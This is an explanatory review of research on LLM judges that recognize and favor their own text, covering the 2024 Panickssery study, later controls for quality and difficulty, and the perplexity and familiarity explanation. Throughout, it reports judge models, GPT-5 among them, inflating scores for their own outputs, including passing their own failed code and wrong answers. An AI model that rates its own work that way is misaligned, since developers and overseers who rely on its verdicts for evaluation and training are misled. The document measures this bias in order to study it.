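# How later research tested the finding that language models recognize and favor their own text

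## The 2024 experiment and its claim about cause

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score texts or choose between them in place of a human rater. Researchers began using the strongest models they had as judges because human ratings of open-ended writing are slow and expensive, and no simple program can grade a summary or a piece of advice. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. LLM judges are "now the default" for assessing open-ended output, according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026).

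Developers use language models as judges in training as well as in testing. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval rank chatbots by a judge's verdicts. During training, a reward model scores another model's answers, and those scores determine which behavior is reinforced. In self-refinement, a model criticizes and rewrites its own draft. The writer and the judge are often the same model or closely related ones. If the judge favors its own writing, it inflates the benchmark scores of itself and of models that resemble it. In training, the same bias rewards resemblance to the judge instead of the quality or safety the developer wanted, and a model that learns from its own verdicts can amplify the bias.

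Zheng and colleagues had looked in 2023 for signs that models favor their own answers when judging. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the judges also favored some models other than themselves. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to call this a bias. They added that a controlled test was difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

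In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked why language models favor their own text. They defined self-preference as a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs over texts by other models or people, and self-recognition as a model's ability to tell its own outputs from such texts. "Self" here means only that the same underlying model produced the text, whatever the prompt, and the definitions don't imply that a model has a concept of itself. Under these definitions, either property can occur without the other. For example, a judge that scores short sentences highly and also writes short sentences will prefer its own summaries even if it can't identify them as its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng hypothesized that LLMs prefer their own outputs because they recognize them, which this report calls the recognition hypothesis.

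### News summaries, two at a time

The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which both include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (the small, seven-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's open model) each summarized the articles, in one sentence for XSUM and in three or four short highlight lines for CNN/DailyMail. The researchers then standardized punctuation, capitals and bullet marks so that formatting would not reveal the source. The same three models served as judges.

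Most of the evidence comes from pairwise comparison. The judge sees an article and two unlabeled summaries, one of its own and one from another source, and answers "1" or "2". One prompt asks which summary it prefers, and a separate prompt asks which one it wrote. The researchers used the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2", rescaled to sum to one, rather than counting answers. Judges often favor a text because of its position, so the researchers ran every pair twice with the order swapped. If *p* is the probability on the judge's own summary when it comes first, and *q* the probability when it comes second, the score is (*p* + *q*)/2. A score of 0.5 is neutral. A judge that always puts all its probability on "1" gets 0.5, since *p* is then 1 and *q* is 0.

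In the individual measurement, the judge sees one summary at a time and either answers yes or no when asked whether it wrote the summary, or rates it from one to five. To compare these results with the pairwise ones, the researchers divided the judge's score for its own summary by the sum of its scores for that summary and a rival's. For example, ratings of 3.0 for its own and 2.0 for the rival's give 0.6.

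When shown one of its own summaries beside one by either of the other two models or a human, GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 had trouble distinguishing its summaries from GPT-4's, and Llama 2 could distinguish its own only from the human ones. All three models did worse when shown a single summary. GPT-4 could still recognize its own work to some extent, though it labeled almost every summary as not its own, including those it had written.

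Preference was just as uneven. Before any further training, mainly GPT-4 showed strong self-preference in pairwise comparisons, with average scores for its own summaries of 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.71 on XSUM. GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 on XSUM but 0.43 on CNN/DailyMail, where it leaned toward summaries from other sources. Llama 2 scored 0.51 on both.

The order of the summaries also had a large effect. Swapping the two reversed the preference in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2. Llama 2 chose by position in most cases, and its score reflects small differences in probability beyond that position effect. GPT-4's preference was more consistent. When the researchers set aside every verdict that flipped, GPT-4 still chose its own CNN/DailyMail summary in 88% of all pairs and the other one in 3%.

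### Were the summaries simply better?

A model may prefer its own summary because that summary is better. The first version of the paper, from April 2024, had no human ratings to check this and relied on arithmetic instead. If two models applied the same standard when comparing their summaries, the scores they gave their own should add up to 1. The scores added up to more than 1, and Panickssery and colleagues inferred that on at least some articles, each model preferred its own summary. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the total can also exceed 1 if one model is a poor judge. Suppose GPT-4 writes the better summary and gives it 0.8, while Llama 2 cannot tell the two apart and gives its own 0.5. The total is 1.3, even though neither model has favored its own summary.

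Panickssery and colleagues added a human check for the version they presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They hired 20 annotators with humanities degrees through the freelancing site Upwork and collected 900 judgments, 300 for each pair of models. The annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, and GPT-3.5's to Llama 2's 58% of the time. So GPT-4 wrote the best summaries, but by a much smaller margin than its own judgments suggested.

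That makes it likely that some of GPT-4's preference was excessive, but it doesn't show how much. Annotators disagree among themselves, which pulls their win rates toward 50%. A single judge that notices the same small advantage every time will produce a much higher win rate, even if it has no bias. The annotators also compared only model-written summaries. All three judges preferred their own summaries most strongly over the human-written ones, and the study has no outside judgment of quality for those pairs.

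### The argument for cause

A correlation between recognition and preference could have many causes, so the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further on a small set of examples) to answer the question "which summary did you write?" Then they measured whether the models' preference for their own summaries had also changed. No training example asked the models which summary was better.

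It had moved. After 500 examples, Panickssery and colleagues report, both models recognized their own summaries with over 90% accuracy, and across the fine-tuned models self-preference rose in a straight line with self-recognition. Training on one dataset also raised both scores for GPT-3.5 on the other. The appendix supports the 90% figure much better for GPT-3.5 than for Llama 2, whose four recognition scores after 500 examples run from 0.45 to 0.79. (The scores are average confidences, not accuracies, so the two sets of figures need not match exactly.)

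Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways, and any of them might have shifted preference. As controls, the researchers therefore trained further copies on tasks that have nothing to do with authorship: picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the one with the better score on a standard readability formula. Other copies learned to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. These are some of the resulting scores for GPT-3.5, where 0.5 is neutral:

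| What GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned to do | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference | CNN recognition | CNN preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognize itself (500 XSUM examples) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Recognize itself (500 CNN examples) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the longer summary (CNN) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Count vowels (CNN) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
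| Pick the more readable summary (CNN) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The control models show the same linear relationship between recognition and preference as the others. Panickssery and colleagues took this as evidence against a confounder, because however training changed recognition, preference changed with it.

There is another way to read the table. In an ordinary experiment the control treatment leaves the outcome alone. Here, training on vowel counts drove both scores on CNN/DailyMail from near neutral down to less than 0.2, so something other than learning about authorship can move the two together. (The copies that always answer "1" land on the line too, but they have to, since the averaging gives them 0.5 on both measures.)

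One candidate is confidence, which could have steepened the line but could not have produced all of it. Panickssery and colleagues observed that fine-tuning for recognition made the judges more confident, and both scores are averages of confidence. A judge that becomes more confident in general will move further from 0.5 on both questions, in whatever direction it already leaned. That fits the CNN/DailyMail scores in the length and vowel rows, where GPT-3.5's slight initial leaning against its own summaries became a strong one, though its XSUM scores in those rows changed little. It does not fit the readability row, where the leanings reversed, or the main result on CNN/DailyMail, where GPT-3.5 went from leaning slightly against its own summaries to scores of 0.96 and 0.97.

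A habit carried over from training is harder to rule out. The training prompts and both test prompts open with the same instruction, about comparing summaries for someone's records, use the same layout, and require the answer "1" or "2". A model that has learned to pick the longer summary may keep doing so when the question changes. Its recognition and preference scores would then both measure that habit and be almost equal, as GPT-3.5's are in every row. Similarly, the copies trained on recognition learned which features mark their own summaries, and may have kept choosing by those features when the prompt asked for the better text. If so, the experiment shows that recognition training can create self-preference, but leaves open whether recognition causes the preference of an ordinary judge that never had such training.

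The April version contains a partial reply. If a model uses wordiness as a cue to recognize its own text, training on wordiness will raise recognition and preference together, and wordiness is part of how recognition works rather than a competing explanation. This is reasonable, but it means that a control result could count against the hypothesis only if training shifted preference and left recognition unchanged. Llama 2's result is close to that. After training to pick the longer XSUM summary, its recognition score on CNN/DailyMail barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.54, while its preference score rose from 0.51 to 0.80.

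A later paper that Feng co-wrote bears on the confidence objection. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) trained judges to claim a different model's text as their own. The judges' preference shifted toward that model, which greater confidence alone would not cause.

The researchers also considered reverse causation, the possibility that the fine-tuned models had begun to write better summaries and recognized them by their quality. To test this, they had judges compare summaries from the fine-tuned models with summaries from the original models. Excluding runs in which training had ruined the model's writing, the average preference for the new summaries was 0.46, slightly below neutral, so better writing cannot explain the trend. The test does not rule out a simpler form of reverse causation, in which a judge that cannot tell which model wrote which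 summary answers the authorship question by naming the summary it prefers.

The last piece of evidence came from a test that needed no training. The researchers added the source's name to each summary in the preference question, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the two names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's score for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with true labels to 0.32 with false ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46, so with false labels both preferred the other source's summary, which carried their name. On CNN/DailyMail the swap had little effect. GPT-4's score fell from 0.94 to 0.89, and GPT-3.5's from 0.46 to 0.40. The swap did not affect Llama 2's scores on either dataset.

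The XSUM result shows that labeling a text with an author can change a judge's verdict. It doesn't show that judges identify the author when nobody tells them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) returns to the effect of labels. GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was strongest on CNN/DailyMail, where a false label made the least difference. Something else outweighed the label there, whether GPT-4's recognition of its own text, the quality of the summaries or their style.

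### What the authors conceded

Panickssery and colleagues were more careful about cause than their title might suggest. They wrote that correlation alone does not prove the hypothesis, and that properly validating it would require tools that did not yet exist for inspecting a model's inner workings. In the April version, they said the experiments could provide evidence for the causal claim "without fully validating it". The NeurIPS version omits that passage, though its conclusion still uses the phrase "initial evidence".

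They also acknowledged that they had not properly controlled for quality. That would take an outside verdict on each pair of summaries, to count how often a judge favors its own text when it is no better or even worse. They claimed only that models that are better at recognizing themselves show more self-preference. They did not test whether a judge prefers a particular summary because it recognizes that summary. Recognition and preference were correlated across pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.41 for GPT-3.5 on XSUM before fine-tuning, but a shared cause would also produce that correlation. They suggested paraphrasing a model's text until the model no longer recognizes it, and then checking whether the model still prefers it.

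The experiment also covered only one task and three models. Panickssery and colleagues cited two earlier results that conflicted with theirs. Koo and colleagues (2023) found less self-preference in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5 on question answering, and Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 was less than 50% accurate at recognizing its own ten-sentence fables.

### Reception

The work came out of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. On 17 April 2024, Panickssery and colleagues posted a summary on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research circulates. The post drew one comment, a question about the arithmetic in an example. NeurIPS 2024 later selected the paper, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, for an oral presentation.

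An early objection appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Panickssery had posted the same summary. A commenter, jimrandomh, pointed out that a judge asked to grade an answer in effect answers the question again and compares the two answers. Two runs of one model will agree more often than runs of two different models, so the judge will tend to mark its own model's answer as correct. The commenter added that the same would happen if one person took a test twice. On this account, a judge could favor its own model's answers without recognizing them.

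Researchers have since asked how much bias remains once judges' ordinary mistakes are separated from favoritism, and what causes the remaining bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduces four well-known self-preference papers with a control group and attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to judges' uncertainty. On the question of cause, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges favor the text most predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it.

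## How much self-preference remains after controls for quality and difficulty

A judge is right to prefer its own answers when they are better than its rivals'. People disagree about which news summary is better, so it is hard to know how often a judge's preference for its own summaries is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested self-preference on questions whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. Shi Feng co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 paper whose finding it tested.

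Eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 series served as judges. Each answered 500 math problems (the MATH500 benchmark), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (from MMLU) and a set of short Python tasks (MBPP+). Every judge then compared its answers with those of the same seven other models. It saw each pair of answers in both orders and could call a tie. A program checked the answers, and its results served as the gold label, an outside verdict on which answer was better.

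Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and they were mostly right to. On math problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen judge, was right about 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. That figure slightly overstates its skill as a judge, because a model that solves most problems its rivals miss would score nearly as well by choosing its own answer every time.

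Harmful self-preference, where the judge favors its own answer although it is wrong or worse, is the more telling measure. Chen, Wei and colleagues counted how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Strong models tended to do this more often than weak ones. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, although it made fewer mistakes than weaker models.

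The 86% average is less reliable than it looks. It weights the seven opponents equally, but Qwen2.5-72B scored 100% against five of them and only about 50% against the other two, GPT-4o and Mistral Small. The perfect scores probably each come from only a few problems, because weak opponents rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B misses. Another strong model, Llama-3.3-70B, had a rate of only 34% on MATH500, though it matched Qwen's 73% on MMLU.

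Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict lowered the rate. On MATH500, the rate fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 60% to 27% for Qwen2.5-14B. The drop was often smaller on MMLU, where the rate for Llama-3.3-70B fell only from 73% to 69%.

### Open-ended answers

Most tasks given to LLM judges have no answer key. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead used a panel of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the gold label. They measured self-preference as the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate the panel gave those answers. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a 52.3% win rate against Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama gave Qwen 50.0% and the panel gave it 54.5%. By the panel's standard, Qwen slightly underrated itself, although comparing its rating with Llama's alone would suggest mild self-preference.

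The panel is a reasonable but rough substitute for human judges. On 100 instructions, it agreed with human annotators about the better answer 74% of the time.

On this measure, larger models looked *less* biased. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points, and the 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1. The results on math and knowledge questions seem to contradict this because they counted only what a judge does when its own answer is worse. This measure takes the net error over all comparisons, and few of a strong model's comparisons are ones where its answer is worse.

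### Questions the judge cannot answer

Harmful self-preference is the rate at which a judge chooses its own answer on questions it got wrong. A model that answers a question wrongly may well also be unable to judge other answers to it. A judge with no favoritism that guesses at random when it can't tell which answer is right would choose its own wrong answer half the time, and so look badly biased.

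The forum commenter objected that a judge in effect answers the question again, which is a more specific version of this problem. A judge that repeats its original mistake will accept its own wrong answer, but it would also accept the same error from anyone else.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this. They first split a judge's bias into two parts. Let accuracy be the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer deserves to win, according to the gold label. Then:

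bias = (1 − accuracy) × (self-vote when its answer is worse) − accuracy × (1 − self-vote when its answer is better)

The bias is a judge's unearned credit minus its unrecognized merit. Suppose a judge's answer deserves to win 60% of the time, and the judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 when it is better and 0.5 when it is worse. Unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, unrecognized merit is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the bias is 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. So a judge that is only guessing when its own answer is worse can still come out as biased.

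The split also explains the apparent contradiction over model size. A stronger judge might write the better answer 90% of the time, and prefer its own answer with probability 0.95 when it is better and 0.8 when it is worse. Its harmful rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but unearned credit is only 0.08 and unrecognized merit 0.045, so the net bias falls to 0.035.

The control applies only to cases where the judge's answer was worse than its opponent's. For each case, Roytburg and colleagues looked for another model's answer to the same question that had also lost to that opponent. They asked the judge to compare this replacement with the opponent's answer. If the judge gives its own losing answer 50% and the replacement 45%, only the five-point difference depends on whose answer it was. The self-preference left after the control is the average of that difference over questions.

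### What survives

The researchers applied the control to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier experiments, including the two above and the 2024 summarization test. Measured self-preference fell by an average of 89.6%, and about half of the results remained statistically significant. The table shows some of the results outside summarization. Its last column gives the number of cases in which the judge's answer was worse.

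| Task | Judge | Vote for own losing answer | Excess over replacement (points) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1% | −1.5 | 71 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7% | −12.6 | 210 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 23.3 | 58 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 | 50 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | −0.4 | 107 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 | 45 |
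| AlpacaEval (open-ended) | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended) | Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 | 873 |

The small models were mostly guessing. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had overrated itself by 41.7 points against the gold panel, chose its own losing answers about half the time and other models' losing answers about as often. On the Python tasks, the raw self-preference rates would have misidentified the judge that most needed fixing. Qwen2.5-3B had the highest raw rate of all eleven judges but no excess after controls, while Qwen2.5-72B had the largest excess and one of the lowest raw rates.

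The remaining self-preference is concentrated in larger models. On MMLU, the excess rises with model size in the Qwen series, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 for successively larger models. On MATH500, however, seven of the eleven judges had an excess of zero or less.

The 89.6% figure is a reduction in the size of the effect, though a plain-language summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* on the conference's website describes it as the share of reported instances in which self-preference is absent. The figure matches a simple average over the 50 results outside the summarization test, with a judge biased against its own answers counted as a reduction of more than 100%. Capping those reductions at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. Either way, most of the raw effect disappears on average, but particular judges could still have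 a large bias.

The control also doesn't establish why judges vote for wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues attribute the part they subtract to uncertainty, and they found that a judge's votes were about as uncertain on replacement answers as on its own. But the subtraction removes the effect of anything that makes a judge favor losing answers in general, including a confident misconception that several models share or a preference for a common style.

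### Shared errors and related models

The main control does not fully answer the forum objection. A replacement answer is also wrong, but it may contain a different mistake. If the judge solves the problem again and repeats its original mistake, its new result will match its own earlier answer but not the replacement. The judge would then favor its own answer because the results agree, without regard to who wrote it.

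An appendix to the paper comes closer to a test. The researchers kept only replacements that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, and averaged the results over the three checkable benchmarks. The excess was then at or below zero for eight of the eleven judges. The other three, all large models, had excesses at least three standard errors above zero: 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. The wording or the reasoning shown could account for these excesses, but agreement on the final answer cannot, because both responses reach the same wrong answer.

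Replacements from related models pose the opposite risk. Some of the answers used as controls for Qwen judges came from other Qwen models. If a judge also favors related models, subtracting its votes for them removes real bias along with the guessing. When Roytburg and colleagues left out replacements from the same developer, the average excess rose only from about 2.0 to 2.3 points. This is more reassuring for the overall figure than for any single model series, because the average includes many judges with no such bias to remove.

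In other settings, judges can substantially favor answers from their own model family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares a judge's ranking of each answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Judges ranked their own answers too high, and answers from their own family too high by about the same amount. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites Pombal and colleagues (2026), who found same-family preference even when judges applied a rubric. If the Qwen judges favored their own family as the medical judges did, the excesses in the table would be too low.

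There are other reasons to treat the numbers with caution. A replacement has to lose to the same opponent, but it can lose by a different margin. Across judges and tasks, the replacements' overall win rates had a correlation of 0.85 with the judges', so the matching works on average. The strongest judges also make the fewest mistakes, which leaves few cases to study. The 20-point excess for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 comes from 20 cases.

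The benefit of step-by-step reasoning is less clear after the control. Roytburg and colleagues call it inconsistent and point to Qwen models that became more biased. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-14B's excess rose from −2.8 points without reasoning to 18.4 with it. But in their full results, the excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 combinations of judge and task, including all five on MMLU. The number of cases with reasoning is very different from the number without it, however, so the two results don't cover the same mistakes.

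### Other controls and newer judges

Nearly all of these judges date from 2024 or earlier. Two studies from 2026 used newer ones and came to different conclusions.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 models to 100 questions on a ten-point scale, and the researchers treated a pair as equal if the average scores were within a quarter of a point. They excluded any judge that could not reliably pick the better answer when the difference in quality was large. They also subtracted a baseline built from comparisons that did not include the judge's own answers. Bias remained, and more capable models were often no less biased and sometimes more biased.

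This method controls for quality differently from the replacement method, but its quality scores are imprecise. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they rated the same answer, about twice the gap allowed between answers counted as equal. Some of the "equal" pairs are therefore unequal, though it isn't obvious why such errors would favor the judge's own answers. The method also doesn't match questions by whether the judge could answer them.

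The second study, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, first compared raw ratings. GPT-5.5 gave its own texts an average of 5.78 and other models' texts 4.92, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 also rated their own significantly higher. Grok 4.3 rated its own texts lower, at 3.68 compared with 4.35 for the rest. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for confounds. Results from newer judges therefore leave open how much self-preference remains after controls, and a raw gap of nearly a point is weak evidence of it.

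### The 2024 summaries again

Roytburg and colleagues also reran the summarization test behind the original claim, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges. GPT-5 supplied the gold labels, using a prompt the researchers had first tuned against a small set of human judgments. When GPT-5 rated a judge's own summary worse than the alternative, the judge still gave it between 47% and 50% of the vote. The control compared this share with the share the judge gave to other models' losing summaries, which was 18 to 23 points higher for both judges on both sets of news articles.

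Taken at face value, this reverses the 2024 finding. It probably shouldn't be. The figures imply that the judges gave the replacement summaries roughly 70% of the vote in comparisons that those summaries had lost according to GPT-5. Either the judges and GPT-5 had different ideas of a good summary, or the replacements were better than the summaries they replaced. The second is quite possible. The replacements for GPT-4 came from newer models, among them Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and a summary that narrowly loses will attract more votes than one that loses badly. A negative excess of this size could reflect that difference in quality and hide a real preference underneath. (Family preference is not the problem here, since none of the replacements came from OpenAI.)

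The samples are also small, from 59 cases for GPT-4 on CNN/DailyMail to 173 for GPT-3.5 on XSUM, and a single model decided which summaries counted as worse. Llama 2, the third judge in the 2024 paper, is used in the rerun only as a source of summaries for comparison. The rerun does show that GPT-4's votes for its own weaker summaries are not evidence of favoritism unless we also know how it judges comparable summaries by others. The 2024 paper did not make that comparison. Its human ratings suggested that GPT-4 overrated itself, but they could not show how GPT-4 judged comparable summaries by others.

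The rerun tests the size of the bias but not its correlation with recognition. It included neither a test asking judges which summary they had written nor the fine-tuning that had moved recognition and preference together. The correlation concerns how preference varies across judges and pairs of summaries, so it could hold even if the average preference were zero.

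## Familiarity and low perplexity as an explanation

Researchers have studied predictability more than any other feature that could lead a judge to favor its own text without recognizing it. A language model can usually predict its own text easily, so a judge that favors predictable text will tend to favor its own.

### What perplexity measures

Researchers measure predictability with perplexity. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Take a text of N tokens, and let p₁ be the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. Then:

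perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose a judge gives the four tokens of one answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625. Their product is 1/16, their average natural logarithm is −0.69, and the perplexity is 2. This means the judge was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If it gives the tokens of another answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The first answer is more predictable to this judge, but the second might be more predictable to another model.

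A model's own text usually has low perplexity for it because perplexity is calculated from the same probabilities the model used to write the text. The model mostly picks tokens to which it assigns a high probability, while another writer may pick tokens to which it assigns a low one. The effect is strongest when the model always picks the most probable token, which is how Panickssery and colleagues generated their summaries. But text from other writers can also have low perplexity. Stock phrases are predictable to nearly every model, and text from one model is fairly predictable to another with similar training.

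According to the familiarity hypothesis, judges favor text that is predictable to them, and they favor their own text only because it is usually the most predictable. If two texts have the same perplexity for a judge, the judge should favor them equally, even if it wrote one of them. Under the recognition hypothesis, the judge should still favor its own text.

### Eight judges on Chatbot Arena

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri tested this prediction in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers to the same request. Eight of the models on the site served as judges: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

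The researchers first measured each judge's bias as the difference between how often it agreed with human voters when they preferred its answer and how often it agreed when they preferred the other model's. GPT-4 agreed with voters in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where they preferred its answer (a rate of 0.945), but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other answer (0.425). The difference, 0.520, was the largest among the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B came next, and three of the weaker models had slightly negative scores.

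GPT-4's unequal record could have inflated its score because voters make mistakes. The measure calculates each rate within its own group, so the imbalance alone would not matter, but when one model nearly always has the better answer, a large share of the votes against it will be mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's answer is really better in 900 of 1,000 comparisons, and voters pick the better answer 90% of the time. GPT-4 will get 820 votes, of which 810 are correct, and the other model will get 180, of which 90 are correct. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 50% of the votes for the other model, which gives a bias score of 0.49 without any favoritism.

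Those numbers are invented, but the error rate is realistic, because two such voters would agree 82% of the time, close to the human agreement that Zheng and colleagues found in 2023. The same arithmetic lowers the score of a model that usually loses, so it could also help explain the negative scores. GPT-4's score of 0.520 is therefore poor evidence of how biased it was.

To test familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues computed the perplexity of both answers for each judge, sorted the pairs into bins by the difference, and calculated how often the judge chose the first answer in each bin. They calculated the same rate for the human voters. This comparison matters because predictable text may also be clearer or more accurate, in which case people would prefer it too. Four of the six open judges (both Vicuna models, Koala and OpenAssistant's Pythia model) favored low-perplexity answers more strongly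 than people did.

The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At a given difference in perplexity, the same four judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts. All six judges also had lower average perplexity on their own answers than on those of others.

This is good evidence that predictability and verdicts are correlated in those four models, but it is little evidence about GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score. The analysis left GPT-4 out because OpenAI's models did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. The models it included were small and already old in 2024. Wataoka and colleagues added judges from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 series, which also favored predictable text more than people did. However, Chatbot Arena had no human votes on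 answers by those models, so the researchers could not compare how the judges treated their own text and other text.

The examples of GPT-4's bias don't obviously point to perplexity either. In one, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave a list, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues suggested that an advanced model may reward answers that follow the same policies it does. If so, it could favor its own answer even if another were just as predictable.

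The researchers also measured perplexity but did not manipulate it. Predictable answers may differ from unpredictable ones in length, fluency or correctness, and the judge may be responding to any of these. The comparison with human voters controls for these differences only to the extent that people respond to them as strongly as models do.

Other work suggests that perplexity is a fairly weak predictor of a judge's verdicts. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and the difference in log perplexity for judges comparing answers in different languages. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. So a judge can have a systematic bias that perplexity doesn't capture, even when its own authorship isn't at issue.

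### Testing both explanations on the same data

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared familiarity and recognition directly. Their judges saw one output at a time and decided whether it met a specific criterion. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts, a program can check every criterion, such as whether the answer avoids commas. On LiveCodeBench, the criteria were 5,685 software tests covering 177 programming problems, and the judge predicted whether the code would pass each test. HealthBench contains medical conversations with criteria written by people, and the majority verdict of five models was treated as correct.

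Twelve models both produced the outputs and judged them. For each judge, the researchers calculated how often it wrongly passed its own outputs on criteria they had failed. They divided this rate by the judge's average rate for models outside its own family. A ratio of 1 means the judge was as lenient toward its own failures as toward those of other models. The measure is a version of harmful self-preference that adjusts for a judge's general leniency.

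GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio on LiveCodeBench, at 20.15. It wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed (128 of 337), compared with an average of 1.9% for tests that unrelated models' code had failed. Even so, 97% of its verdicts overall were correct.

Much of that ratio could arise because GPT-5 rarely fails a test, and a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot than a weak one's. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio fell to 5.45 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.14 against gpt-oss-120B and 12.33 against Qwen 3 235B. Each comparison rests on 209 to 247 tests, and the 95% intervals are wide (6 to 39 for Qwen), but all three are well above 1.

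Even this does not isolate favoritism, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. The forum objection therefore still applies. GPT-5 may repeat its original mistake when it judges its own code, which could happen without familiarity or recognition.

The researchers also left GPT-5 out of the comparison between the two explanations, because measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities. The nine remaining judges were open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss series. For each judge, the researchers sorted all the outputs into four equal groups by perplexity and calculated the ratio within each group. Separately, they asked each judge whether it had written each output, and split the judge's own outputs by its answer. The table shows the combined ratios for the nine judges.

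| Benchmark | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Own outputs recognized | Own outputs not recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |

Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference on LiveCodeBench remained when they compared only highly predictable outputs, and that it differed greatly depending on recognition. They concluded that self-preference was related to recognition and output length, but less so to perplexity.

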